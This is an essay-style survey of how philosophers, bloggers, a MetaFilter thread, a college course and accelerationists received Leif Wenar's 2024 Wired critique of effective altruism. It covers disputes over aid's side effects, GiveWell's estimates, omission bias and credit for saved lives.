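# How critics and the press received Leif Wenar's "The Deaths of Effective Altruism"

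## What Wenar argued and the criticism it joined

Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford University, published the essay "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" in the magazine *Wired* on 27 March 2024. It criticizes effective altruism (EA), a movement whose followers, often called EAs, use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The essay came out a day before a New York court sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried, once among the movement's largest donors, for fraud at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he ran until it collapsed in November 2022. *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (Schliesser, 2024) reproduces the line under the essay's title, which invites readers to put Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy" on trial as well.

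### The movement and its main ideas

EA took shape in the second half of the 2000s, largely among Oxford philosophers and the founders of a few charity-rating organisations. In *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew cites estimates of 7,400 active members and $46 billion in pledges, though some of that money was lost when FTX collapsed.

Much of effective altruism's moral argument goes back to a 1972 article by Peter Singer. Singer argues that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. He draws from this the general principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. The principle applies at any distance, so he concludes that people in rich countries ought to give to charities that save lives in poor ones.

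A donor who accepts this still has to choose a charity. GiveWell, an evaluator founded in 2007 by two former hedge-fund employees, recommends charities by their estimated cost-effectiveness. For several of them, it estimates the cost per life saved, which is the donation needed on average to prevent one death. Distributors of malaria nets have long ranked high on its list. Pettigrew writes that, by EA estimates, the £200,000 that five years in a British nursing home might cost would prevent the deaths of fifty children.

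Earning to give extends the same reasoning to careers. A graduate takes a well-paid job, for instance on Wall Street, and donates much of the salary. If the employer does harm, defenders argue that somebody else would have taken the job and given nothing away. Amia Srinivasan's 2015 review in the London Review of Books, *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, recalls that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity set up by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, raised eyebrows when it advised graduates to become philanthropic bankers.

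Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Nathan J. Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, explains it through Singer's pond example in the magazine's *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*. Singer asks why we care less about a child who is far away, and longtermists ask the same about a child who will live far in the future. Because future people could vastly outnumber the living, many longtermists put preventing human extinction ahead of reducing present poverty.

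### "Poverty Is No Pond"

Wenar had been arguing with Singer for more than a decade when the *Wired* essay appeared. His chapter "Poverty Is No Pond: Challenges for the Affluent" came out in 2011 in *Giving Well*, a collection on the ethics of philanthropy that he edited with Patricia Illingworth and Thomas Pogge. According to *Risky Giving*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, the chapter criticizes Singer's 2009 book *The Life You Can Save* for being too optimistic about how much anyone knows of a donation's effects, and for failing to stress that every donation carries some risk of harming people in extreme poverty.

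On the first point, Wenar wrote that outside audits of aid organisations checked their finances but not the results of their projects. On the second, he replaced Singer's pond example with one in which you give cash to a stranger, who sets off with other strangers to rescue children from a lake. The only way to the water is through a crowded party on a pier without railings, and some of the dancers may fall in. As Wenar read it, Singer's principle counted only the giver's losses, not the risk to the dancers.

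*Risky Giving* grants that Singer's pond example contains no such risk but doubts that the omission refutes his principle. Singer meant "sacrifice" to include breaking a duty not to harm others, as Wenar acknowledges in a footnote. The risk may also be small enough to accept. A parent who drives two children six hours to Disneyland exposes both to a chance of death for the sake of one child's weekend, and few people would call that wrong. The post compares this with a $50 gift that would treat 100 children for worms. The comparison is a guess, and the post concedes that it is harder to extend to very large donations. On audits, GiveWell had by then spent years examining results, which weakens the first complaint more than the second.

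Wenar's next major work, *Blood Oil* (2016), turned to institutions and has little to do with charity. It concerns the trade rules that let whoever controls a territory by force sell its resources abroad. Wenar's remedy is for rich countries to use their own laws to stop their citizens from buying what amounts to stolen goods.

### The claims of the *Wired* essay

The essay opens by advising anyone who meets an effective altruist to "ask them how many people they've killed". The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell quotes the line in *Moral Misdirection*, a hostile reply. The provocation rests on the 2011 argument about the side effects of aid, now aimed mainly at GiveWell.

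Another hostile reply, *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique Of Effective Altruism*, quotes many of Wenar's examples of harm from aid. Charities that hire health workers away from government jobs can raise infant mortality. Aid flowing into a poor country can increase attacks by insurgents. People fish with malaria nets, and Wenar accuses GiveWell of staying silent while research on the possible harms accumulates. His most concrete case comes from GiveWell's write-up of a vaccination charity, which mentions that a bandit looking for the charity's cash killed two people and abducted two children. Wenar objects that GiveWell left these deaths out of its calculation of the charity's effects. He also wants evaluators to show harms beside the lives saved, where casual donors will see them.

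Readers disagreed at once about how far the essay opposes aid itself. In *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people*, the economist John Quiggin, signing as John Q (2024), took its central premise to be that development aid generally does more harm than good. Derek Bowman replied in the comments by quoting Wenar's statement that accepting known risks of harm "absolutely does not mean that “aid doesn’t work.”" Wenar grants that giving can be admirable and notes that doctors too prescribe drugs with known side effects, but he rejects the claim that aid does nothing except improve poor people's lives.

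Going by that passage, Wenar's complaint is about incomplete accounts, and a donor could accept it and keep giving. But Quiggin's darker reading also has some basis in the essay. Wenar describes a dinner where he asked young aid workers which charity saves the most lives. "None of them," one replied, to laughter, and by dessert they were describing nights spent hoping that their projects did more good than harm. These stories imply a harsher criticism than Wenar's stated thesis, and much of the later dispute comes from that difference.

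The second line of criticism concerns numbers and is aimed mostly at MacAskill. For example, he had written that giving $3,000 a year to the Clean Air Task Force, a lobbying group, would cut carbon emissions by 3,000 metric tons a year, or a dollar a ton. *Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024), a discussion on the EA Forum, the movement's main message board, quotes Wenar's account of where the figure came from. In this account, a research assistant of Toby Ord, another founder of EA, chose a favoured technology and found that the group had lobbied for it. He then asked the group's staff, some of its funders and some unnamed sources how well its best campaigns had worked, and used "best guesses" and "back of the envelope" sums to turn the answers into dollars per ton. Wenar calls the result "Strong hyping of precise numbers based on weak evidence".

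Another example, which Leiter (2024) reprints with approval in *Philosopher Leif Wenar on effective (i.e., short-term, measurable) altruism*, comes from MacAskill's defence of aid in general. In response to the charge that aid has achieved little, MacAskill pointed out that life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa had risen from 36.7 years in 1950 to 56. Wenar calls this "pure hooey", since even aid's keenest supporters would not credit it with the whole gain. He is also scornful of MacAskill's competence as a philosopher, which put off several EAs who thought some of the criticism fair.

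Wenar attributes the bad numbers to EAs testing their reasoning mostly by debating one another online. With little outside feedback, he argues, the view that wins is usually the one a high-status member states most confidently. His third claim, which follows from this, is that the people affected by aid cannot hold donors or charities accountable, and so cannot correct them. Schliesser finds a related point in the essay, that long-distance aid predictably benefits those who make careers in it and distorts local incentives and power, while its effect on the worst off remains unclear.

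Wenar concludes that those who intervene in poor people's lives should shift power to them where possible and be accountable for the results. He proposes a "dearest test" for big decisions, in which you look someone you love in the eye and say that you would go ahead even if they were among the people who might be hurt. His closing example is Aaron James, a philosopher and surfer who helps people he knows on an Indonesian island and tries to hand the decisions over to them. Unlike an online donor to a village in Malawi, James has to face the people he helps if something goes wrong. One of the first disputes among philosophers was whether Wenar meant this as a model for others or only as an illustration of accountability.

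The last part of Wenar's case concerns Bankman-Fried, who was an undergraduate when MacAskill met him and recommended earning to give. Wenar presents the fraud as what the philosophy leads to when someone acts on it with enough money. He treats longtermism as a related failure because nobody living in the far future can report back, so its estimates can never be tested. The student who posted the essay to the EA Forum thought that none of these episodes was new on its own, and that the essay's real contribution was to connect them into a pattern.

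### Critics before and after FTX

Philosophers and economists had been criticising EA for years by then. In a 2015 *Boston Review* forum, Singer made the case for the movement and others replied. The economist Daron Acemoglu worried that when outside charities take over services people expect from the state, it becomes harder to build trust in the state and develop its capacity. Angus Deaton, also an economist, argued that poverty is fundamentally a political problem and that aid often makes the politics worse. Both were writing about foreign aid, which makes them Wenar's nearest predecessors. Some defenders had a low opinion of the criticism from philosophers. In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, Jeff McMahan called it "often derisive and contemptuous in tone" and weak in argument. EAs later criticised Wenar's *Wired* essay in almost the same words.

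Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research in New York, made the most sustained attack from the left. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary (2021) objected to EA's method and its politics. The method comes from consequentialism, the theory that the right action is whatever produces the best outcome, and she thinks talk of doing the "most good" is confused. Her political objection was that EA attracts funds because it suits the institutions that cause some of the harms it addresses. Her evidence came mainly from animal advocacy, where EA ratings had turned evaluators into "king-makers" who could defund groups that did not fit their measures.

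*The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* (2023), which Crary edited with Carol J. Adams and Lori Gruen for Oxford University Press, addresses only the animal-focused part of EA. According to Pettigrew's review, most of its objections would apply equally to the work on human poverty if they apply at all. Its contributors set impartial calculation against an ethics of care, in which obligations grow out of particular relationships. One of them defends spending $600,000 to diagnose cancer in a companion pig. They also fault EAs for not starting from the voices of the people they mean to help. Two chapters illustrate this problem with campaigns for meat substitutes, which have little to offer poor communities in the United States or people outside Brazil's cities, who can neither afford the products nor find them in a shop. Wenar's complaint about accountability closely resembles this criticism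 about voices.

The failure of FTX drew attention to longtermism. Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) covers the financial ties in one paragraph. FTX's charitable fund, which MacAskill advised, had committed $14 million to his Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to a second organisation he advised. Crary accepts the press's moral criticism of these ties but calls it "desperately incomplete". She objects that longtermists add up well-being across trillions of possible lives, which makes any disaster short of extinction, including climate change, look minor. She also objects that they don't examine the economic system behind such disasters. Bankman-Fried is a symptom in her account, while Wenar gives him a larger part.

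In May 2023 Émile Torres, an intellectual historian, made a similar criticism in the *Current Affairs* interview with Robinson. Torres argued that EAs work within existing systems and rarely ask how colonialism or capitalism produced the poverty they relieve, and that longtermism's promise of astronomical future value can be used to excuse almost anything done now. Both speakers were far less critical of malaria nets. Robinson called some of EA's conclusions on charity "pretty helpful", and Torres thought one might even applaud the spirit behind them. Erik Hoel had made nearly the same distinction in August 2022 in *We owe the future, but why?*, which describes EA as good in practice but bad in its philosophical reasoning.

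Smith-Ruiu (2024) attacked the culture around EA in *Neo-Utilitarians Are Utter Philistines*, published three days after Wenar's essay. The piece begins with Bankman-Fried in prison and the "fully automated tech feudalism" he helped to bring about. Schliesser read the two essays together as "mighty takedowns" and thought Smith-Ruiu's was better written.

Like all these writers, Wenar distrusted calculations made from a distance, disliked effective altruism's closeness to great wealth, and was convinced that FTX revealed something about the movement's ideas. He gave politics less weight than most of them did. Schliesser found it odd that Wenar, who had written *Blood Oil*, said so little about the borders and institutions that divide rich donors from poor recipients.

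Wenar's essay differed from other criticism by directly attacking GiveWell, its spreadsheets and its recommended charities. Other critics had tended to leave global health alone, or to concede its value before moving on to longtermism or capitalism. Even Deaton, a critic of aid in general, had written that health campaigns against single diseases saved millions of lives. One participant in the EA Forum discussion agreed that the movement often claims more precision than it has, but was puzzled that Wenar had targeted the "least controversial predictions and strongest evidence base".

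Left-wing critics soon drew on Wenar's essay. At a public debate in July 2024, Crary (2024), in *Debate about Effective Altruism*, listed four concerns. She had raised three of them before, about justice movements, unaccountable money and longtermism. The other, which she listed first, was that aid is more complicated than EAs admit. In support, she cited Wenar as having noted that some interventions they had long promoted "might be more harmful than beneficial". That is a stronger claim than the one in the passage Bowman quoted, in which doctors are right to prescribe drugs despite their side effects.

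## Philosophers' arguments for and against the essay

### The first responses

Brian Leiter, who runs a widely read blog about academic philosophy, endorsed Wenar's essay on 28 March 2024, the day after it appeared. He called it "basically right" and drew one lesson from it, that EAs stress short-term, measurable effects and then measure them badly. The rest of his post is an excerpt attacking MacAskill, and he doesn't discuss how well Wenar's examples support the essay's conclusions. Other philosophers also seem to have welcomed the essay. In the comments on Wenar's later *Open Letter to Young EAs*, Chappell recalled prominent academics sharing the essay as proof that they had been right to dismiss EA. Philosophically Speaking, a podcast on new scholarship in political and social philosophy, gave Wenar an episode on the essay and linked to it as the "paper".

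Pettigrew posted a critical reply on his blog on 3 April. Chris Bertram of the group blog Crooked Timber shared it, remarking that people had been sharing Wenar's piece without "a sober assessment of the merits of his arguments". As Schliesser quotes him, Pettigrew found two premises in the essay. The first is that the charities GiveWell recommends have bad consequences as well as good ones. The second is that nobody can be sure which consequences they will have, and that evaluators have sometimes withdrawn an endorsement for this reason. Pettigrew granted some of the harms but denied that either premise is a reason to abandon effective altruism. Most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty, so he thought a preference for helping people nearby would "entrench inequality and abandon those with the greatest need".

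Schliesser's own post followed on 5 April. He had called the essay a mighty takedown, but he sided with Pettigrew on GiveWell. He was willing to stipulate that GiveWell does more good than harm, though he called this an "uncalculated opinion", and he saw no reason to criticise people who work there or donate through it. He was much more critical of the movement, which he said had gone "all in" on Bankman-Fried and seemed to have absorbed the economic interests of billionaires. He also suspected that the careers people choose in order to earn to give might do net harm to the world's poorest.

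Schliesser's main philosophical complaint was about the shallow pond thought experiment. Someone who sees a child drowning doesn't need to ask how the child got into the water, and it would be unseemly to stop and do so. Schliesser thought that a donor concerned with development does need to ask about causes, because unjust rules or past oppression may be what keeps people poor. The pond case also involves no borders or governments, and one person can complete the rescue, whereas changing institutions takes collective action. He contrasted effective altruists with Jeremy Bentham's nineteenth-century followers, who also wanted to do the most good but campaigned for education, impartial courts and representative government. He called it a "category error" for philosophers to model our agency on such simple cases and leave out power altogether.

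Wenar added to the pond example a crowd of bystanders whom the rescue might hurt. Schliesser's objection is different, because it would stand even if GiveWell counted every harm perfectly. It is also easier for donors to accept, since they could still buy malaria nets while campaigning for better institutions.

Quiggin's response, on 17 April, was the harshest of these. Before reading the essay, he had commented under Pettigrew's post that its argument sounded like that of coal and gas supporters who suddenly discover the environmental costs of wind turbines. After reading it, he called it "shoddy" and found three fallacies in the passage on life expectancy that Leiter had reprinted. He objected that MacAskill's being "silly" would not make his claim false, that Wenar's disbelief was not evidence against it, and that aid may have caused part of the rise in African life expectancy even if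 it did not cause all of it. He calculated that one added year of life expectancy would amount to at least a billion years of life, which would cost about fifty times as much to achieve through medicine in rich countries.

The last of these points matters most, but Wenar commits a fallacy only if he meant to show that aid achieves nothing, rather than just that MacAskill had exaggerated.

### Whether the essay says aid does more harm than good

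Quiggin was sure that Wenar meant the larger claim, and he thought it would also count against other ways of helping people. Some aid workers lie awake wondering whether they do any good, but social workers, teachers and university professors express similar doubts after a bad week, and opponents of the welfare state are always ready to list its unintended consequences. He took the past decade of austerity as evidence that not helping people is much worse.

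Bowman's reply quoted Wenar's denial that "aid doesn't work" and set out Wenar's argument as he read it. On this reading, a serious analysis of an aid project needs good evidence about both its benefits and its harms. EAs' evidence about benefits is often speculative, and they often show no interest in evidence about harms, so they are not usually doing serious analysis. In that case, Bowman concluded, "the movement is just pretense." He also accused Quiggin of ignoring the details. In his first version, Quiggin had treated fishing with malaria nets as a far-fetched hypothetical, which he corrected after another reader sent him reports that people do it.

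Bowman's version of the argument doesn't assume that aid does net harm, so most of Quiggin's objections don't apply to it. A weakness of Bowman's version is that Wenar took his vaccination example from GiveWell's own write-up, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of interest in harms. The example better fits Wenar's narrower complaint about what GiveWell leaves out of its calculations. Even if EAs' evidence is often poor, that alone doesn't show that the whole movement is a pretence.

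A reader signing as Mr^2 challenged Bowman, arguing that if Wenar wanted only a fuller account of risks, EAs could readily agree, since they argue about how to do such calculations all the time. But then it is hard to see why the essay includes passages such as the story of the philosopher-surfer, which seem to attack the idea of choosing charities by cost-effectiveness. To support that attack, Wenar would have to show that the harms are not clearly much smaller than the benefits. *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique Of Effective Altruism* makes a similar point more rudely. Its author could accept every claim in the essay and still believe only that some EA charities are bad in "a bunch of random ways".

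Some of Wenar's admirers shared Quiggin's reading. Under Schliesser's post, a reader named Kent defended the essay against Pettigrew and saw the dinner with the aid workers as the key to understanding it. Kent took Wenar to be saying that the work of EA and GiveWell is "probably not a net positive to the world". A reader signing as engels, who disliked the essay, thought it favoured helping the poor in a more personal and less rationalistic way.

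In the passage Bowman quoted, Wenar accepts that giving to aid can be admirable despite known risks, so Quiggin was wrong to say that Wenar thinks aid is generally counterproductive. But accepting this doesn't commit him to thinking that GiveWell's charities in particular do more good than harm, and his readers had little evidence on that question except the anecdotes. Kent's comment suggests that a sympathetic reader could easily reach the conclusion Wenar had disowned.

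Crary's use of the essay in *Open to Debate* (2024) falls between these readings. She said Wenar had "noted" that some EA programmes might do net harm, which is a claim about a possibility and about some programmes, not aid in general. The essay gives her some support, since the true total might be negative if an evaluator leaves harms out of its calculation. But the same could be said of nearly any programme whose side effects nobody has fully measured. Neither Bowman nor Schliesser, the two readers most concerned to state Wenar's argument fairly, reports him as estimating that the harms of a particular EA programme exceed its benefits. The point about withdrawn endorsements comes closest, but an evaluator can drop a charity because its benefits turned out small. "Noted" is therefore too strong a word for what Crary drew from the essay.

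### The harms of doing nothing

Chappell had a different objection, which doesn't depend on what Wenar believed about aid. In *A trilogy on anti-philanthropic misdirection*, Chappell (2024) argued that public writers should try to make their readers' beliefs more accurate, especially on the most important questions. A writer can fail at this without saying anything false. *Moral Misdirection* gives the example of Don, who shares news of every violent crime committed by an immigrant and ignores those committed by native-born citizens. Each story is true, but Don's audience ends up believing that immigrants are dangerous. Chappell thought Wenar had treated charity in a similar way by dwelling on rare side effects. Wenar's denial that "aid doesn't work" did not change Chappell's mind, since Don could also say he had nothing against immigrants.

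Chappell developed the point in a comment under the *Open Letter to Young EAs*. Some copies of the comment omit his name, but its writer refers to Chappell's post "Good Judgment with Numbers" as his own. He accused Wenar of "extreme omission bias", which means judging the harms of acting much more severely than the harms of failing to act. Wenar tells donors to picture vividly the people their gift might hurt, but never the child who gets malaria because they kept their money. Chappell preferred the kind of exercise that the philosopher R. M. Hare recommended, which has no such bias built in.

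Chappell then applied Wenar's standard to the essay itself. He argued that if it persuades some readers not to donate, more children will probably die of malaria, and he could not understand why a writer so concerned about side effects seemed unworried by this one. He compared the essay to discouraging vaccination by publicising rare bad reactions.

Another commenter thought this unfair, arguing that Wenar never tells people to stop giving and that a reader put off GiveWell's list might donate to something just as good. GiveWell considers only charities that can absorb large sums, so it may pass over small ones that are equally effective. Chappell agreed that better options might exist but replied that the essay had not recommended any. Neither had figures on what the essay's readers did with their money, so they could only guess how many lives were lost because of it.

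The criticism of Wenar's "dearest test" is stronger. Wenar's own comparison with medicine supports it, because a doctor who prescribes a drug with known side effects also considers what the untreated disease would do. A defender could answer that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, as many moral philosophers believe. That position is respectable, but Wenar would have to argue for it, and he instead assumes it by leaving the people whom inaction would hurt out of his test. The distinction between causing a death and failing to prevent one also fits some of his cases badly. In the vaccination example, a bandit killed the two people, and the charity's part was to keep cash where he might look for it.

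In the discussion under Quiggin's post, Bertram recalled a related remark by the philosopher G. A. Cohen that people who are too sceptical about the effects of charity to give should be just as sceptical about much of what they spend on themselves. People who keep their money instead of donating it will usually spend it on something, and few of us investigate the side effects of a holiday or a new phone.

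In his second reply, *Good Judgment with Numbers*, Chappell (2024) responded to Wenar's scorn for EA's estimates. He argued that people should neither follow a formula blindly nor throw the numbers out. In his view, a person of good judgment uses them alongside other considerations. Wenar could probably accept this, since his complaint about the Clean Air Task Force figure was that a precise number was based on weak evidence. They disagree about whether a rough estimate is still worth having when nobody has a better one.

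### What Wenar would have donors do instead

Pettigrew also complained that critics of EA too often find fault "without offering a workable alternative". Schliesser reports that Pettigrew criticised Wenar's own alternative too. Schliesser agrees with him and calls the alternative "hyper-individualist". Both seem to have been thinking of Wenar's closing example, the surfer Aaron James.

A commenter named Matt thought both had badly misread a popular article. He wrote that Wenar obviously wasn't suggesting that everyone should do what James did. In Matt's reading, Wenar's point is political: poor people need their own institutions and solutions, which outsiders can sometimes help to build, and James is an example because he tries to "shift his power" to the islanders. Schliesser replied that a noble effort by one man in a faraway place has nothing to do with collective agency. Matt conceded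 that the essay could have made the political point more clearly.

Matt's reading fits *Blood Oil* and Wenar's principle of accountability. Donors can learn from it how to behave towards the people they help, but very little about where to send their money.

Schliesser thought there were other ways to reduce poverty. South Korea was very poor half a century ago and is now rich, and he was fairly confident that foreign charity was not among the main causes. Better institutions, freer trade and freer movement might do more in the long run than any donation. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims that EA is the only option. It is less helpful to someone deciding what to do this year because, as Schliesser says, individuals generally can't change institutions on their own. He also suspected that Pettigrew would not demand an alternative from critics if EA made the world worse. The strength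 of Pettigrew's complaint therefore depends on whether EA's harms outweigh its benefits.

In the comments on the same post, the political theorist Chris Armstrong wrote that Wenar, who proposed trade bans in *Blood Oil*, "simply refuses to engage with" the extensive literature on economic sanctions and on what often happens to the poor when outsiders stop trading with their country. Armstrong had some sympathy with Wenar's criticisms of EA, but he found this omission baffling in someone who defends his proposal by its consequences. Schliesser agreed that the proposal is not very helpful when judged by its consequences.

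Two weeks later, Bertram raised the same question under Quiggin's post, asking whether Wenar's import tariffs and bans might also have unintended consequences. Armstrong replied that Wenar was one of several political philosophers who had drawn gloomier conclusions from research on aid than the research supports. He blamed this partly on their colleagues, who often don't feel confident enough with the data to challenge them. Another reader noted that free-trade lobbyists use the argument from side effects against almost any regulation of supply chains, such as the European Union's restrictions on palm oil linked to deforestation. Quiggin applied the same argument to the surfer. Giving islanders proper fishing nets might be what James's friends want, but on Wenar's reasoning it could cause more overfishing than the occasional misused malaria net.

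Armstrong's argument is compatible with Wenar's demand for better accounting. If charities have to count the harms they cause to bystanders, so do people who propose trade bans. Wenar can't consistently distrust malaria nets because of uncounted side effects while recommending a policy whose likely side effects he has not examined.

### The "Open Letter to Young EAs"

Wenar replied on 11 October 2024 by posting a link to his *Open Letter to Young EAs* on the EA Forum. He said that responses to his essay, especially from young EAs, had prompted the letter. The later part of the 17-page letter is largely advice to its readers on developing good judgment and getting feedback from outside the movement.

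Wenar conceded little about GiveWell, though his letter gives EAs some credit for their work on farmed animals and lead. It also explains the purpose of the *Wired* essay. One commenter was grateful for this, because the essay had seemed to argue for a certain method of delivering aid. That suggests Matt was closer to Wenar's intention than Pettigrew was. Wenar also gave reasons for his harsh tone, but they did not convince everyone. Chappell complained that Wenar had dismissed his critics as "extreme" without answering their arguments about inaction.

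The letter's main argument against GiveWell is about who gets credit for saving a life. GiveWell estimates that a donation of about $4,500 saves one. Wenar objects that a malaria net protects a child only because many other people also contribute, from the workers who make and deliver it to the mother who hangs it over the bed. The donor's share of the credit is small if it is divided among all of them, and zero if it all goes to the last person in the chain. He concludes that the number of lives donors have saved is "small or even zero".

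Several commenters replied that this answers the wrong question. A donor deciding whether to give wants to know how many more people will live if they do, and that number doesn't depend on how the credit is divided. One commenter gave the example of a diner who saves a choking man with the Heimlich manoeuvre. The diner has saved a life, and so, in a sense, have the instructor who taught the diner and Henry Heimlich, who invented the technique. Their three totals add up to more than the number of people saved, but the diner still has good reason to save the man. Chappell added that Derek Parfit had identified this mistake in *Reasons and Persons*, where he called it the "share of the total" view. Neel Nanda, another commenter, pointed out that the conclusion fails even on Wenar's terms. If GiveWell's donors have helped to save 200,000 lives and deserve only one per cent of the credit, their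 share is still 2,000 lives.

The point about credit therefore fails as an argument against donating, but it has more force as a complaint about how people talk. A commenter imagined an aid worker in Uganda who spends weeks handing out nets in the heat for low pay, then watches an American donor take credit for every life saved. Two organisations that each claim the full effect of a joint project will also count the same lives twice. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a longtime EA, thought Wenar had noticed something like this without stating it clearly, but Chappell saw no sign of it in the text.

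The letter also raises a question that Wenar thinks EA's leaders neglect, whether they know enough to make recommendations "that will be high stakes for other people's lives". One sympathetic commenter thought people should also ask what would be lost by waiting for better knowledge, and who else will act in the meantime if they don't. This is a milder form of Chappell's objection, and it would improve Wenar's question without replacing it.

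Many forum members voted the letter down, and one refused to read it because Wenar had not corrected what that member saw as errors in the *Wired* essay. Others asked members not to vote down a serious attempt by an outside critic to talk to them. Cotton-Barratt, in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's quick takes*, wrote that the letter "has significant flaws, but also has a lot going for it", and recommended it to anyone thinking about what EA should become. He rejected Wenar's conclusions and thought the test of imagining a loved one should also cover inaction, but he found the exercise useful for people who spend much of their time reasoning in abstractions.

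## Use of the essay in the press, online and in teaching

Outside academic philosophy, many people seem to have shared Wenar's essay, but few wrote about it at length. One opponent wrote in *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique Of Effective Altruism* that it "seems to be getting a lot of hype", but no established newspaper or magazine appears to have published a full response. Most of the still traceable response comes from a few bloggers, one long discussion thread and a college course, all within the year the essay came out.

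### Bloggers and a MetaFilter thread

On 1 April 2024 a blogger reprinted long excerpts from Wenar's essay under the title *Nice Lede*. The title praises the essay's opening line. The other excerpts cover Bankman-Fried, the movement's money and longtermism, but not the side effects of aid. The blogger concludes that EA gives the very rich a moral excuse for getting richer.

The excerpts include Wenar's account of how Bankman-Fried reasoned. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Wenar's example is a $100 stock with a 60 per cent chance of gaining $10 and a 40 per cent chance of losing $10, which has an expected value of $102. Investors use this method every day. Wenar writes that EA offers it as "a life hack for morality" and that Bankman-Fried applied it to every decision, and he therefore calls Bankman-Fried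 "the perfect prophet of EA".

A second blogger, in a short post also titled *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, picked out a related passage. In it, Wenar writes that someone who earns to give and thinks every moment should be optimised for profit will never pay for "boring grown-up things like auditors and a chief financial officer". The blogger called this "absolutely bankrupt thinking" and thought it was common. The passage works better as a description of Bankman-Fried than as an objection to expected-value reasoning, because a competent calculation would include the chance that a company without auditors collapses.

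*Nice Lede* loses some of Wenar's meaning when it says that EA considers future people more valuable than people today. In the passage the post quotes, Wenar says that longtermists give unborn generations equal worth, and that those generations might matter more in total because there could be so many more people in them. An online Buddhist library recommends *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* "for everyone", but its catalogue entry doesn't discuss the argument.

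MetaFilter, a site where members post and discuss links, has a much fuller record of what general readers thought. Kattullus (2024) linked to the essay there on 18 April in *I still wanted to help*. The thread drew 84 comments, and 48 members marked it as a favourite.

Most MetaFilter commenters disliked EA, and many had clearly disliked it before they read Wenar. In a comment with 110 favourites, mhoye recalled having said the same thing elsewhere and accused EA of "turning smart kids into political NPCs", the background characters of a video game, who pose no threat to the wealthy. Another comment, with 85 favourites, compared longtermism to opposition to abortion, because people who don't exist yet "can never disagree with you". Some members also had an old grudge against GiveWell over its past behaviour on the site. The favourites show which opinions were popular there, but they are weak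 evidence that Wenar changed anyone's mind.

Some members did agree with Wenar's point about accountability. A member called Frowner wrote that activists learn early that the people who need a project should direct it as far as possible, and the comment received 59 favourites. Fewer members discussed the evidence against particular charities. One of them, lookoutbelow, praised Wenar for naming "specific bad numbers and bad projects", in a comment that received seven favourites.

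The thread also contained some dissent. Garm accepted Wenar's criticism of the movement but wanted to keep Singer's shallow pond example, having used it to persuade people to give. Another member asked Kattullus which of Singer's premises was false, given that charities buy vaccines and fewer children die as a result. Navelgazer replied that a rescuer at a pond can see the whole situation, but a donor on the other side of the world can't see who else the money affects. The gift might still do more good than harm, but that is harder to know. Wenar made a similar argument in 2011, and it gives donors a reason to investigate before they give.

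Theiform worried that the essay and the thread seemed to attack charity in general. If people can argue that donations let bad governments avoid their duties, conservatives can argue something similar about social programmes. NoxAeternum answered that charity is "a poor replacement for good governance", but that this doesn't make charity bad in itself.

Mr.Know-it-some, a donor to GiveWell and GiveDirectly, had read the essay to find out what to do differently and concluded that the answer was apparently to take up surfing and befriend someone in Indonesia. The donor also asked why Wenar, who wants donors to shift power to the poor, had not mentioned GiveDirectly, which gives very poor people cash to spend as they like. Another commenter, Frowner, suggested following small projects on social media, answering vetted appeals from individuals, and giving to local organisations and political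 campaigns.

These suggestions are more practical than what most of the philosophers offered, but they don't meet Wenar's own standard. A small project's social media posts are unlikely to reveal its side effects. Frowner thought a local tenants' group would probably have side effects no worse than those of buying a coffee, but GiveWell could make much the same argument about malaria nets.

### A course at Pomona College

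Pomona College's *Effective Altruism* (2024) is a set of notes for a fall 2024 course called Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being. The class read Wenar's essay alongside Singer's *Boston Review* article and the replies by Acemoglu and Deaton. The notes describe Wenar as a former believer and his criticisms as "wide ranging". The writer of the notes best remembered the criticisms about the quality of EA's evidence, which on Wenar's telling "is not great".

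The writer then discusses, in the notes, research by the economist Eva Vivalt on development programmes such as microloans, deworming and cash transfers. For nearly every type of programme, the results varied widely from study to study, and any clusters were around zero. The writer imagines Deaton and Wenar saying "I told you so", but admits to not really hearing it.

Vivalt's findings fit Wenar's complaint about precise numbers, because a programme that worked in one place may do little in another. They are less relevant to his complaint about side effects, since a programme can fail to produce a measurable benefit and still hurt no one. The notes also go further than the findings they report when they call most studies of charities "worthless". If results vary a lot, a donor has more reason to look at the evidence for a particular programme in a particular place. The notes show that at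 least one teacher thought Wenar's magazine essay worth assigning alongside the work of two well-known economists.

### A welcome from accelerationists

Wenar also won approval from people with very different aims, including Guillaume Verdon, who posts on X as Beff Jezos. Verdon is a leader of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to develop faster. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* describes it as a "pro-AI backlash movement" that sees EA as the second coming of Ted Kaczynski, who killed people with mail bombs in a campaign against modern technology.

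According to a commenter on the EA Forum, Verdon linked to the essay with the words "It's over. We won." The commenter, who considered the essay a hatchet job, presumed Verdon meant that Wenar had discredited everyone trying to slow AI down.

If Verdon did mean that, the essay gives him little support. A person can agree with Wenar that nobody can test longtermist estimates and still worry that AI will hurt people alive now. The excerpts in *Nice Lede* mention the AI industry only briefly, when Wenar says EAs filled the board of a technology company, apparently OpenAI, and "later almost crashed" it.

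Critics on the left such as Crary and Torres think EAs disturb the economic system too little, whereas accelerationists think EAs get in the technology industry's way. In 2021 Crary wrote that EA had "mostly gotten a pass", despite some grumbling and mockery from activists. Both the left-wing critics and the accelerationists could welcome an attack on the movement's reputation without agreeing with Wenar about malaria nets, or with each other.

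### What critics wrote about in 2026

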